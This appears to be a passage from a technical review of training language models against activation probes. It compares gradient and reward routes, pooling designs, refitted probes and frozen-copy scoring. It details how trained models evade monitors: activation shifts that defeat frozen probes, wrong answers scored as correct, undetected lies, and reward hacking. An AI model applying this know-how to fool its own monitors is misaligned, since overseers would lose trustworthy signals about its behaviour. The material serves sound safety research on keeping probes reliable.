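√(n / (n + d + 1))

With d = 4,096, one measurement gives a similarity of 0.016, 80 give 0.14, and about 4,100 give 0.71. Backpropagation gives exactly 1 from a single token. Evolution strategies do roughly the same kind of search based on measurements, but over the model's weights, which far outnumber the entries of an activation. This explains the inefficiency that Salimans and colleagues warn about. Policy gradient does not carry out this search.

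Still, a reward that carries little information can defeat a probe quickly if the model has little to learn. The Countdown models needed little more than a few stock phrases to get high scores from the correctness probe. Picking one writing style out of 1,000 takes only about ten bits of information (2¹⁰ is 1,024), although sampling noise means that training needs many more responses than that number suggests.

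The limit of about one bit per response isn't fundamental to reinforcement learning either. *sft v rl* (2025), a blog post that collects researchers' reactions to the argument, reports Susan Zhang's objection that the limit comes from giving a single binary reward for the whole response. Rewarding individual tokens would let the information grow with the response's length. Many probes already score every token, so a developer could use those scores as rewards without passing gradients through the probe.

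The post also relays Rishabh Agarwal's point that a reward confirming a one-in-a-million success should change the weights more than one confirming a one-in-ten success. The surprise is about 20 bits in the first case and 3.3 bits in the second. So a rare response that the probe misses can have a large effect on the weights once the model samples it, even though the average response conveys very little information.

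### The step counts side by side

The clearest timings come from the frozen harmfulness probe in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* and the Countdown runs by Yeung and Ramaswamy. Wong and colleagues' coding runs give a looser upper limit.

| Run | Route | Responses per step | First clear failure | Responses by then | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness, Llama 3 8B | Gradient | 16 | Within 5 steps | 80 or fewer | Activations crossed the boundary |
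| Countdown, from the checker-trained model | Reward | 128 | About step 40 | About 5,120 | Wrong answers scored as correct |
| Countdown, from the model before reinforcement learning | Reward | 128 | By step 20 | 2,560 or fewer | Wrong answers scored as correct |
| Code, probe fitted to other tasks | Reward | 256 | Within 200 steps | 51,200 or fewer | Text first, then activations |

Yeung and Ramaswamy give a batch size of 128, which is taken in the table to mean responses, not prompts. If that is right, the gradient run defeated the probe in about one-eighth as many steps as the first Countdown run, and with about 1/64 as many responses.

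Neither ratio measures the effect of the route alone. The Countdown model had half a billion parameters, and the harmfulness model had 8 billion. The harmfulness run also used a learning rate five times as high. Its probe scored every token of a response, while the Countdown probe scored one token per response. The KL penalties also differed in strength and in the text they applied to.

A more basic problem is that the runs recorded different events. Llama's activations moved, while the Countdown model changed what it wrote. Backpropagation has no term that directly favours text the probe misjudges, so we can't infer from its five steps how soon it would produce the Countdown failure.

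The starting model also considerably changed how soon the probe failed, even when the route was the same. In the Countdown run where the probe failed sooner, training began from the earlier model, but the probe had been fitted to the checker-trained one.

The two Countdown runs look more alike when compared by KL divergence than by training steps. The first run was still close to the checker's score at a divergence of 0.10 but not at 0.23, and the second had clearly failed by 0.15. Both could have failed at a similar divergence, which the second run reached in fewer steps.

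Slow evasion isn't necessarily expensive. The two Countdown runs and their later evaluations cost about $185 in total.

### Two kinds of training in one study

Wehner and Fritz come closest to comparing the routes within a single study. They trained the same model both with a toxicity probe in the loss and by DPO on pairs of replies ranked by a probe. DPO is not reinforcement learning, but it also passes no gradient through the probe.

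They tested each model on 100 toxic prompts and used a separate text classifier to judge its replies. Before training, 22% or 23% of replies were toxic. To check how far any damage spread, they also measured two fresh probes and two *held-out probes*. They had fitted the held-out probes on separate data before training and never trained the models against them.

| Training | Toxic replies | AUROC, training probes | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, fresh probes |
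|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, no probe | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, one probe in the loss | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, ten probes in the loss | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |
| DPO, pairs chosen by a text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, pairs chosen by one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, pairs chosen by ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

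DPO looks better both for reducing toxicity and for keeping the probe useful. It reduced toxicity by more than a third, and the probe that chose the preference pairs still ranked toxic and harmless replies well. Putting a probe in the loss barely slowed the rise in toxicity. General language ability does not explain the difference, because within each method the models predicted Wikipedia text about equally well with and without a probe.

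However, the two routes weren't tested under the same conditions. Only the fine-tuning data, which was toxic, worked against the probe. For DPO, the probes scored the original model's activations on 50,000 of its own candidate replies, the kind of text Wehner and Fritz had fitted them on. During fine-tuning, they scored the changing model's activations on 10,000 human comments, averaged over each batch.

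All the DPO scores came from the original model, so the result is closer to a test of scoring with a frozen copy than of reinforcement learning against a live probe.

The most surprising result is that held-out and fresh probes did worst on the classifier-based model, which was not trained against a probe. Wehner and Fritz suggest that choosing pairs by probe score encourages the model to keep the features that distinguish toxic replies from harmless ones. However, DPO's loss depends only on the probabilities of the two replies in each pair, so it does not directly reward keeping those features readable by a probe.

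Chance is another possible explanation. If the AUROC figures come from the same 100 replies as the toxicity rates, the classifier-based model's 0.770 is based on only 11 toxic examples and has a standard error of nearly 0.09. Wehner and Fritz ran each method once and describe their results as noisy.

Using several probes made little difference to behaviour. For fine-tuning, Wehner and Fritz tried averaging ten probes, picking one at random for each batch, and using them in turn. Across four penalty strengths, the average toxicity rates were 39%, 39% and 35%, so they chose the third method, but it did not beat a single probe in the main test. With DPO, ten probes raised the held-out AUROC from 0.938 to 0.994 but did not reduce toxicity. Wehner and Fritz conclude that refitting a probe after training usually makes a large set of probes unnecessary.

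The study also can't show which method would disable a working monitor first, because it reports AUROC rather than the share of toxic replies caught at the original threshold.

### Does the slower route damage more probes?

The person who answered Nanda in early 2026 guessed that training with gradients through a probe defeats only that probe, while reinforcement learning defeats probes in general. If that is right, speed may be the wrong thing to worry about.

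Geometry supports the claim about the gradient. Suppose training shifts activations along −w until the training probe's score has fallen by 3. If a second probe has weights of the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.25 to the first, its score falls by only 0.75. A harmful token that started at 2 on both probes then scores −1 on the first and 1.25 on the second, so only the second probe still flags it. Wehner and Fritz's fine-tuned model shows a similar pattern. Compared with training without a probe, AUROC fell by 0.032 for the single training probe and by 0.010 for the held-out probes.

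New text is different because every monitor has to process it, so text that exploits a weakness shared by several monitors gets past all of them. Wong and colleagues found some evidence of this with language models acting as judges. Training against one judge reduced its accuracy by 43% and reduced the accuracy of three judges not used in training by 30% to 34%. They caution that the judges or their prompts may have been too weak.

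Their results for activations suggest the opposite. They fitted probes at five layers to the same examples but used only the layer 22 probe in the reward. On unchanged text, scores fell sharply at layer 22, less at layer 18 and not at all at layer 9, and they rose slightly at layers 27 and 35. So a reward can shift activations mainly around the probe it uses, much as one would expect from a gradient.

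How far the damage spreads may therefore depend more on whether the model evades the probe by changing its text or its activations than on whether it receives a gradient. Reinforcement learning favours changes to the text, which gives some support to the worry about wider damage. But the judges read only text, and the five probes all came from the same training data, so neither test shows whether independently fitted probes would also miss the new text.

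Another argument in the same discussion was that a reward model with a linear output layer is almost a probe on the last layer, and that developers have long trained against such models without obvious harm to interpretability. The comparison is weaker than it looks because a reward model is usually a separate network, so the model in training can influence the score only through its text.

The reply to the guess about wider damage was that nobody knows how easily probes break, and that researching the question would be better than arguing about it.

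### The experiment that would decide it

A matched experiment would start from one model, one frozen linear probe and one set of prompts, and train four versions:

- **Gradient:** backpropagate through the probe's score.
- **Live reward:** use the same score as a reward, read from the model in training.
- **Frozen-copy reward:** use the same score as a reward, read from the original model.
- **No probe:** train on the task reward alone, to measure ordinary drift.

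All four would use the same adapter size, number of responses per step and KL penalty, and the same policy gradient algorithm for the task reward. The probe would score the same tokens and pool them in the same way. Equal penalty coefficients would not produce equal pressure, so the researchers would need to try a range of coefficients and learning rates for each setup, then compare the earliest failures among settings that preserve the model's general ability. They would also need two versions of the task, one in which bad behaviour earns more than good behaviour and one in which it doesn't, because this difference had a large effect in the coding experiments.

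The researchers should define failure in advance. The probe could reasonably count as defeated when it catches less than half the share of bad responses it caught at the start, at a threshold set for 1% false alarms, while a separate judge finds at least half as much bad behaviour as before. The main result would be the number of responses scored by that point. Since the gradient route may defeat the probe within 80 responses and the reward route may take 50,000, the researchers should test the probe after 16, 32, 64 responses and so on.

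At each test, the researchers would run the probe on both the trained model and the original model, using the same text, to distinguish evasion through changes in activations from evasion through changes in the text. They would also record KL divergence, computing time and the performance of held-out probes trained on different data and at different layers.

Each version would need many runs, because even if none of ten runs fails, the true failure rate could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. Wong and colleagues' runs took 8 to 12 hours each on one H200 GPU, so ten runs of all four versions on one task would need about 320 to 480 GPU-hours, not counting any search over settings.

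If the live reward failed much sooner than the frozen-copy reward, changes in activations would be speeding up evasion. If both failed at about the same time, new text would be the more likely cause of the evasion. Both guesses from early 2026 would be partly right if the gradient defeated one probe within 100 responses, while the reward took 10,000 but also defeated the held-out probes.

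## Which probe designs hold up: linear, mean-pooled, max-pooled or attention-based?

When a model is trained against a probe using reward alone, how the probe combines its token scores seems to matter more than whether it scores each token linearly or non-linearly. Simple averaging does worst, and it misses harmful requests in long prompts even without training against the probe. A better pooling rule probably offers much less protection when gradients pass through the probe, because one shift in the activations can lower the mean, maximum and attention-weighted average of the token scores together.

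### Scoring tokens and pooling the scores

Names such as "linear probe" and "attention probe" blur two design decisions, which Bajwa and Poesio treat separately. One is how to turn a token's activation hₜ into a score zₜ. A linear probe uses zₜ = w·hₜ + b, while a non-linear probe first passes hₜ through a small neural network, so its boundary can curve. The other is how to turn the n scores in a response into a single number s:

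mean: s = (1/n) · Σ zₜ

maximum: s = the largest zₜ

attention: s = Σ aₜ · zₜ, where aₜ = exp(q·hₜ) / Σ exp(q·hⱼ)

The weights aₜ are positive and add up to 1. The probe learns both the query vector q and the scoring vector w, so it learns how much weight to give each token as well as how to score it. The open-source research group EleutherAI gives its attention probes several *heads*, each with its own query and scoring vector, and adds up their outputs. On one collection of text-classification datasets, eight-head probes mostly beat mean pooling, while one-head probes had mixed results.

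Either kind of scoring works with any of these pooling rules, but the order of scoring and pooling can matter. For a linear probe with mean pooling, averaging the activations before scoring gives the same result as averaging the scores. With max pooling, the order can change the result, so two "max-pooled" probes can disagree about the same text. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) includes a version that takes the maximum of each activation entry across tokens before scoring. Suppose two tokens have activations (3, 0) and (0, 3), with w = (1, −1) and b = 0. Their scores are 3 and −3, so the maximum score is 3, but the entry-by-entry maximum is (3, 3), which scores 0.

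"Attention" is ambiguous too. Gupta and Jenner's attention probe uses attention to mix information from earlier tokens into each token's score, then pools the scores by taking their unweighted mean.

### The effect of length

Suppose a response has 100 tokens, ten scoring 4 and ninety scoring 0. For the attention probe, let each token's weight be proportional to exp(zₜ), so a token scoring 4 gets about 55 times the weight of a token scoring 0. The table shows what happens as we add more tokens that score 0.

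| Length | Mean | Maximum | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 0.40 | 4 | 3.43 |
| 200 tokens | 0.20 | 4 | 2.97 |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 0.00004 | 4 | 0.002 |

If the threshold is 1, the mean-pooled probe misses the response once it is longer than 40 tokens. The attention probe misses it beyond about 1,650 tokens, and the max-pooled probe always catches it.

A learned query can separate the tokens more sharply than this, but the separation required grows with response length. For the ten high-scoring tokens to hold half the total weight, each must have 9 times the weight of a harmless token in the 100-token response and about 100,000 times in the million-token one. The gap in q·h must therefore grow from 2.2 to 11.5. Fitting a probe only on short text puts little pressure on it to learn the larger gap.

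Max pooling avoids dilution but produces more false alarms. *Certainty Pooling for Multiple Instance Learning* (2020) points out that one wrongly high score is enough to cause a false positive. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, a harmless text would trigger an alarm 0.01% of the time at 100 tokens and 63% of the time at a million tokens. Real token scores aren't independent, so these figures are only illustrative, but longer text still gives a max-pooled probe more chances to be wrong.

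### Pooling in production

Kramár and colleagues ran into both problems while building probes for Gemini. Their probes read users' prompts, and their long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly code. To create long attacks, they placed a harmful cybersecurity request before, after or inside a similar amount of code. They fitted all the probes in the table below on short prompts.

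| Scoring | Pooling | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear | Maximum of a running average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Non-linear | Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Non-linear | Maximum | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Non-linear | Attention within short windows, then maximum | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The first two rows give the clearest evidence about pooling because both probes use linear scoring and learned their weights with mean pooling. Changing the pooling rule after training reduced missed attacks from nearly all to fewer than one in fifty, but caused many more false alarms. On harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity, the false alarm rate rose from 8% to 75%.

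Non-linear scoring barely helped the attention probe on long prompts. The five designs' miss rates were much closer on short attacks, ranging from 9% to 15%.

Kramár and colleagues selected the windowed design for further tests. It computes an attention-weighted average for every run of ten consecutive tokens and uses the largest average. If the ten high-scoring tokens in the earlier example are adjacent, their window scores 4 however long the text is. If a window contains one stray token that scores 4 and nine that score 0, a plain average would give 0.4, while weights proportional to exp(zₜ) would give 3.43. How well this design filters out stray scores therefore depends on the weights it learns.

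Training on long prompts can prevent the attention probe's failure. When the researchers also fitted one on long prompts, it missed 1.3% of long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.2% of long harmless prompts. This training took 22 times the resources, so they wanted a design that would generalise from short prompts.

Changing a probe's pooling rule after fitting it is risky. When Kramár and colleagues fitted a probe with attention pooling and then used max pooling at test time, it caught every long attack but flagged 44% of long harmless prompts. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), max pooling was worse in all six comparisons when the probe's direction came from the last token alone, lowering AUROC by up to 0.10. A direction that works at one token position may give erratic scores at others.

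The choice of pooling method matters much less when the text resembles what the probe was fitted on. On a set of public classification datasets, Kramár and colleagues found that the median AUROCs of attention and max-pooled probes were within 0.01 of each other. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* reports that attention did worse than mean pooling, especially on longer responses, when the probe's input was an activation's distances from reference examples. With ordinary activations, the two methods performed about equally well.

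Even small changes in wording can affect all these designs. In *Latent Undertow* (2026), a study of typos, pooling over many positions limited the performance loss from localised typos to half a percentage point. Typos spread through the text still lowered the performance of attention and max pooling by about 3.8 points.

### Resistance under reward-only pressure

In these tests, the monitored model did not change to suit the probe. Gupta and Jenner found that when models were trained against probes using reward alone, mean-pooled linear probes missed 59% to 82% of harmful responses at a 1% false positive rate, while attention probes missed 1% to 2%. Two max-pooled runs and one attention run ended in useless output. The researchers caution that probes that resisted the training may have been hard to optimise against rather than fundamentally robust.

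Those attention probes also average their token scores, so the comparison doesn't show that averaging is always the weak point. An average may be much harder to evade when each token's score draws on the earlier text than when each token is scored separately. The comparison also provides little evidence about attention pooling with a learned query, the kind that missed most of the long attacks on Gemini.

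The length example suggests why max pooling could make evasion hard to learn. If a 100-token response contains five high-scoring tokens instead of ten, the mean falls from 0.40 to 0.20 and the attention score from 3.43 to 2.97, but the maximum stays at 4. A reward based on the maximum therefore doesn't change with this partial improvement. If every response in a GRPO group has the same maximum, the probe's part of the reward has no effect.

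Max pooling could be useful to a developer who wants better behaviour, because it removes some of the small steps towards evasion but still lets the model earn the full reward by refusing. A refusal with no high-scoring tokens gets a low score under all three rules. Max pooling also fits the estimate that changed text accounts for about 70% of the lost recall, since adding harmless text cannot lower a maximum.

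But a missing learning signal is weaker protection than a probe that can't be evaded, since a max-pooled probe may still work after a training run only because the model never produced a response that evades it. The same lack of partial credit can also slow useful learning, because a response with half as much harmful content may receive no more reward than the original.

### Where each rule sends the gradient

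Gradients through the probe remove much of this difficulty, because they give the direction of the update even when the model hasn't sampled a better response.

The pooling rule determines which tokens receive that gradient. *A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions* (Wang, Li and Metze, 2018) derives the slopes of the pooling functions for systems that detect sounds in recordings, and the same calculus applies to a probe. The table gives the slope of the pooled score with respect to each token's score in the 100-token example.

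| Pooling rule | Each token scoring 4 | Each token scoring 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Maximum | 1 for the highest, 0 for the others | 0 |
| Attention, weights proportional to exp(zₜ) | 0.134 | −0.004 |

Mean pooling pushes equally on every token. Max pooling sends the whole gradient to one token, and if two tokens tie exactly, the software has to choose one or divide the gradient between them. For this form of attention, the slope is aₜ(1 + zₜ − s). It is negative for the harmless tokens because raising their scores also raises their weights, which pulls the average away from the tokens scoring 4. (The scores in the sound study were probabilities between 0 and 1, for which this slope is always positive.)

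Max pooling passes the gradient through only the highest-scoring token, which may slow training or make it less stable. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) warns of this problem when max pooling is used to train a model that evaluates reasoning steps. But a model can still learn to evade a max-pooled probe. The same weights produce every token's activations, so an update that lowers the highest score will often lower the others too. If a different token then has the highest score, the next update acts on that one.

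Lowering every token's score by the same amount works against all three rules. The slopes in each row of the table add up to 1 across the 100 tokens, so if training lowers every token's score by 3, the mean, the maximum and the attention-weighted score all fall by exactly 3. This also holds for linear scoring with a separate learned query, because adding the same vector d to every activation changes every q·hₜ by q·d, which cancels when the probe normalises its weights. For the same w and the same required drop in score, the shift that defeats a frozen linear probe therefore needs to be no larger under max or attention pooling than under mean pooling.

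Attention pooling has a further weakness. With a separate query and linear scoring, the slope with respect to an activation is

∂s/∂hₜ = aₜ · [w + (zₜ − s) · q]

The first term changes the token's score, and the second changes how much weight it gets. Training can therefore lower the pooled score by shifting weight away from high-scoring tokens. If all the weights in the example became equal, the pooled score would fall from 3.43 to 0.40 without a change in any token's score. Wang and colleagues saw something similar while fitting their detector. In a recording with no bus in it, the attention weights fell mainly on moments with low bus scores, so several seconds of wrongly high scores had little effect on the total. This can't happen with max pooling, because the pooled score is always the highest individual score.

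### Evidence from training with gradients

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* averages a penalty of max(0, 1 + zₜ) over all tokens, where zₜ is the probe's score on token t. The paper did not compare pooling rules, but we can infer that this loss is stricter than averaging the scores, because low scores can't offset high ones. For example, if ten tokens score 4 and ninety score −1.56, the mean score is about −1, which looks safe, but the average penalty is still 0.5.

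In the frozen runs, this penalty fell to zero while the models kept giving harmful answers, so every token in those batches scored −1 or below. Any mean or attention-weighted average of those scores would also be −1 or below. Max or attention pooling of the same linear scores would not have caught those answers. Non-linear scoring and multiple probes didn't prevent evasion in that study either.

This is good evidence that changing only the pooling rule won't make a frozen linear probe hold up. A probe fitted with max or attention pooling from the start could still work, because it would have different weights and might rely on other features.

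More direct evidence is mixed. Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) found in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* that gradient-based attacks could reduce the recall of harmfulness probes from 100% to 0%, although most of their monitors averaged scores over tokens. McGuinness, Serrano and colleagues (2025) report in *Neural Chameleons* that attention probes held up better than single linear probes after training with gradients through probes, but still lost recall.

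A developer could reasonably prefer a windowed or max-pooled probe for monitoring long text, and perhaps as a reward. But neither use justifies backpropagating through a frozen probe.

### Untested combinations

None of these studies kept the token scorer fixed and changed only the pooling rule while training a model with gradients through the probe. Such a comparison would also have to fit each probe with the same pooling rule it will use later, because the Gemini results show that a mismatch can badly distort performance. Learned-query attention and the windowed design still need to be tested directly as rewards.

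The harmfulness runs with gradient access also didn't test long outputs. Their answers were at most 256 tokens, while the long Gemini prompts were more than 3,000 times as long. At 256 tokens, the attention score in the worked example would still be 2.76, above a threshold of 1. A model that writes long chains of reasoning before it answers could dilute the score far more, but it would also give a max-pooled probe many more chances for false alarms. The short runs don't show which effect would dominate during training.

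The models trained against probes are also small and fairly old. Gupta and Jenner's comparison covered models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the newest of them from 2024, and tested only harmfulness. McGuinness and colleagues used models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and left larger ones to future work. Kramár and colleagues worked with a much more capable commercial model but did not train it against their probes. It is therefore unclear whether max-pooled or attention-based probes would hold up when a current frontier model is trained against them, especially for a property such as deception, which may not show up in a few clearly suspicious tokens.

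## Can the probe still be trusted afterwards, and what protects it?

A developer who has trained a model against a probe should test the probe again before trusting it. In most experiments so far, a new probe could still detect the property in the trained model, even when the original probe had stopped working. Four safeguards make evasion either harder or easier to notice.

| Safeguard | Evasion by activations | Evasion by text |
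|---|---|---|
| Updated probes | Harder, because the boundary follows the activations | Possible if the labelled examples don't cover the new text |
| Frozen-copy scoring | Earns no reward | Still possible |
| Multiplying the probe's score by a verified result | Earns little unless the result is correct | Earns little unless the result is correct |
| Held-out probes | Noticeable if only the training probe fails | Noticeable if the probes have different blind spots |

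### Updated probes

The second half of *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* repeats the harmfulness runs but refits the probe after every model update. For each refit, the researchers ran the current model on the same 1,500 labelled answers and trained the linear probe for another 2,000 steps from its previous weights.

With this change, shifting all the activations together barely lowers the loss. In the earlier example, adding one vector to every activation lowered every score by 3. The labelled answers shift too, so refitting raises the probe's constant b by 3 and restores the original scores. The loss can stay low only if the model's own answers come to resemble the benign examples, or if the harmful and benign examples become impossible to separate.

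Harmfulness fell much further than with frozen probes. The table shows the average scores on the 40 new harmful prompts.

| Model | Before training | Frozen linear probe | Updated linear probe | Updated non-linear polytope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Abliterated Llama 3 8B | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.05 |

Fitting a new probe after each update worked about as well, with scores between 0.05 and 0.22. The polytope did slightly worse than the linear probe when frozen, but better on both models when updated.

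The researchers also trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, against updated deception probes. They measured honesty with MASK, a benchmark that compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when asked plainly. The honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a linear probe, to 0.70 with the non-linear polytope and to 0.75 with a linear polytope. When a user demanded an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original model invented a whistleblower and a suppressed discovery. The model trained against the non-linear polytope replied that the fossil evidence was overwhelming.

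These gains are probably slightly overestimated, because the researchers used MASK itself to choose each run's most honest checkpoint and the test had only 100 prompts. With that few prompts, each score has a standard error of about 0.05, so the differences between the three probe designs could easily be noise.

Even if the probe is updated during training, the model could in principle still evade it by changing the text it writes. The probe is always refitted on the same labelled answers, so it does not learn to recognise new kinds of harmful writing.

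### What fresh probes could still read

After training, the researchers fitted fresh linear probes and tested them on held-out answers from the same datasets. The table gives the AUROC at the best layer.

| Model and property | Before training | After training against the updated linear probe | After training against the updated non-linear polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, harmfulness | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
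| Abliterated Llama 3 8B, harmfulness | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-14B, dishonesty | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The harmfulness probe's direction turned by up to about 90° during training. By comparison, *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) fitted new probes to 30 models after ordinary fine-tuning on different personas. The new probes had an average cosine similarity of about 0.97 to the original probe, an angle of about 14°.

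However, the angle between two probes also depends on how researchers fit them. Wehner and Fritz's ten toxicity probes were about 76° apart (an average cosine similarity of 0.25), although all ten used activations from the same unchanged model. A 90° turn therefore doesn't show that the model's representation of harmfulness turned equally far. Still, a turn that large means a developer should monitor the trained model with a refitted probe.

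The AUROC figures come from existing answers in the probes' datasets, so they show that the trained model still processes harmful text differently from harmless text, but not how many of its own bad answers a probe would catch at a strict threshold. The deception probes also transferred poorly to MASK, where their AUROC was 0.73 before training and 0.69 to 0.72 afterwards, compared with near-perfect figures on their own dataset.

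### What the improvement cost

The models in the harmfulness runs did not learn to refuse harmful requests clearly. At the selected checkpoints trained with updated probes, at most 1% of responses were explicit refusals. More often, the models changed the subject, wrote something that only looked like compliance, or produced broken text. When asked for a strategy for posting fake Amazon reviews, the Llama model wrote an introductory line and then counted from 1 to 61.

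A large share of the responses were incoherent, especially Mistral's. The probe loss penalises harmful activations but contains no example of a good answer, so incoherent text can satisfy it. Such text also scores low on harmfulness because it is useless to someone planning a crime, so the score can make a damaged model look better than it is. Responses in the honesty runs stayed coherent.

Harmless fine-tuning could also remove the new behaviour by accident. When the researchers fine-tuned the Llama model trained against the updated polytope on 400 harmless conversations, its harmfulness score rose from 0.09 to 0.83. The ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct stayed at about 0.12 after the same fine-tuning. However, models trained with updated probes resisted abliteration, which changed their scores by no more than 0.07 but raised the ordinary model's score from 0.09 to 0.76.

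### Does repeated refitting make a model unreadable?

Neel Nanda worried more about updated probes than frozen ones. After training against a frozen probe, a developer can probably fit a new one that works. But each time the probe is refitted, training pushes against whatever the new probe can detect, so Nanda expected repeated refitting to eventually produce a model that no probe can read.

The September 2026 results are evidence against this worry for short runs. Training with updated probes lowered AUROC by at most 0.03 on the probes' own datasets (see the table of fresh probes). On other data, the largest drop was 0.06, for Mistral on answers to the fine-tuning prompts. However, some later layers became harder to read when the researchers fitted a new probe from scratch at every step, which gives some support to Nanda's view.

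The runs lasted only 50 steps for harmfulness and 30 for honesty. The model could also lower its loss by behaving better, and once it did, little pressure on the activations remained. If the task rewarded bad behaviour, the pressure would last as long as training did, which is closer to the situation Nanda had in mind.

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) provide broader evidence from vision and language models with up to 32 billion parameters. They distinguish between concepts that move to a new direction, disappear from a layer, or remain in a form that only a non-linear probe can read. In most of their settings, a refitted linear probe recovered the concept. If the refitted probe fails, a developer needs a non-linear probe to tell whether the information is gone or has only changed form.

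### Scoring with a frozen copy

Frozen-copy scoring removes the incentive to change activations instead of trying to keep up with the changes. Let s₀(y) be the score that the probe gives when the original model reads the response y. The quantity to maximise becomes

J = Σ P(y) · [R(y) − λ · s₀(y)]

Only P(y), the probability of a response, depends on the weights of the model being trained, so the activation term is zero. Two sets of weights that give every response the same probability earn the same reward, even if their activations differ.

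This holds for any optimiser, so it is a stronger guarantee than keeping gradients out of the probe. When a probe reads the model in training, evolution strategies raise the weight b from the earlier two-response example, which lowers every reading without changing the text. When the probe reads a frozen copy instead, raising b doesn't change the reward, so evolution strategies don't favour it. Choosing the highest-reward model from ten runs also doesn't favour one whose activations have drifted in a direction that lowers the probe's readings.

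This method requires an extra pass through the original model for every response. With LoRA, developers can switch the adapter off for that pass, so they don't need to store a second model.

The trained model can still evade the probe through the text it writes. Cundy and Gleave's lie detector read only the original model, yet some of their trained models told undetected lies in more than 90% of responses. A frozen copy's activations also can't reflect anything about the trained model that the text doesn't reveal. If the trained model has learned a fact that the original hadn't and then lies about it, the original may represent the lie as plausible.

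Frozen-copy scoring protects the reward during training but doesn't guarantee that the probe will work on the trained model, because activations can still drift as a side effect.

### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

The largest demonstration of frozen-copy scoring is the hallucination experiment by Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire. The company sells tools for this kind of training, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

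They asked Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model, for long factual answers on subjects such as law and biology. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with access to web search, checked about 5 million claims in these answers, and the researchers used its verdicts to fit their probes. Training then worked as follows:

1. One probe marks the factual claims in an answer, and a second estimates the chance that each claim is false.
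2. If the chance is at least 70%, the model gets a separate prompt asking it to keep, correct or retract the claim.
3. The frozen copy reads the model's reply. A third probe scores corrections, and a fourth scores retractions.
4. The frozen copy also acts as a judge of the wording. An illegible reply earns −0.2 and a vague one earns 0, whatever the probe's score. For other replies, the reward comes from the probe's score, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95.

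A reply gains nothing further once its probe score passes 0.95. Without such limits, training might favour odd text that happens to produce extreme scores.

After 360 steps, the complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Most of the reduction came from inserting corrections into an answer as the model wrote it. The trained model's unaided answers contained 10% fewer hallucinations. The corrections themselves contributed another 13 percentage points, and their effect on the accuracy of later claims contributed 35. Prasad and colleagues reduced hallucinations in later claims by 24.9% by inserting corrections from the original model, without reinforcement learning.

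The trained model does not seem to have lowered its hallucination count by saying less, since its answers contained 63.4 factual claims on average, compared with 63.6 before training. Gemini preferred them to the original model's answers 50.9% of the time. But Gemini also provided the labels for the probes and most of the final evaluation, so both could miss a false claim that Gemini judged to be true. The researchers checked some of its verdicts by hand.

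The reward probes still worked after training. The trained model wrote 32 possible replies to each flagged claim, and the probes chose one. The chosen replies were about equally good whether the probes read the trained model's activations or the original's. This is encouraging, but it tests only how the probes rank replies to the same claim, and the comparison used a single seed.

The probe that flags false claims also remained useful on the trained model. When no corrections were inserted, 88% of the claims it flagged were hallucinations, but it caught only 61% of all hallucinations. These figures include mistakes by the probe that marks the claims, so comparing them with the flagging probe's validation AUROC of 0.94 can't show whether training made that probe worse.

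It's unclear how much the frozen copy helped preserve the probes, because reinforcement learning without a probe can also leave them almost intact. Prasad and colleagues conclude that correcting errors was easier to learn than evading the probes in this case, and they caution that more optimisation could change that.

### A closer comparison with gradients

Fel and colleagues, who also work at Goodfire, tested a frozen-copy reward in the same harmlessness setting as the September 2026 study. They computed their probe's direction by subtracting the average harmless activation from the average harmful one. At the same level of general ability, models trained with this reward were less harmful than those trained with updated probes, and their harmfulness was easier to monitor.

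Frozen-copy rewards did better in the comparison, but the cause is unclear because the two methods differ in the kind of probe, whether a gradient passes through it, and which copy of the model it reads.

In Fel and colleagues' reward-hacking experiments, the original probe became substantially worse when gradients passed through its score, even in runs where training suppressed the hacking. Better behaviour is therefore not evidence that the original probe still works. Refitting a linear probe restored monitoring. When no gradient passed through the score, the original probe stayed largely reliable across the runs they evaluated.

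### Multiplying by a verified result

A developer who can check results independently can use the check to limit what the probe is able to reward. Yeung and Ramaswamy used

r = v × p

where p is the probe's estimate that an answer is correct. The checker's score v is 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong one and 0 for one it can't parse, which is why a wrong answer could earn at most 0.1. Adding the two scores wouldn't give this protection. A wrong answer with p = 1 would earn 1.1, while a correct answer with p = 0.05 would earn 1.05.

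The limit works against both kinds of evasion because it applies whether new text or new activations raised p. It prevented the collapse in the Countdown experiment, although a correct answer with p = 0.05 still earns less than a wrong one with p = 1.

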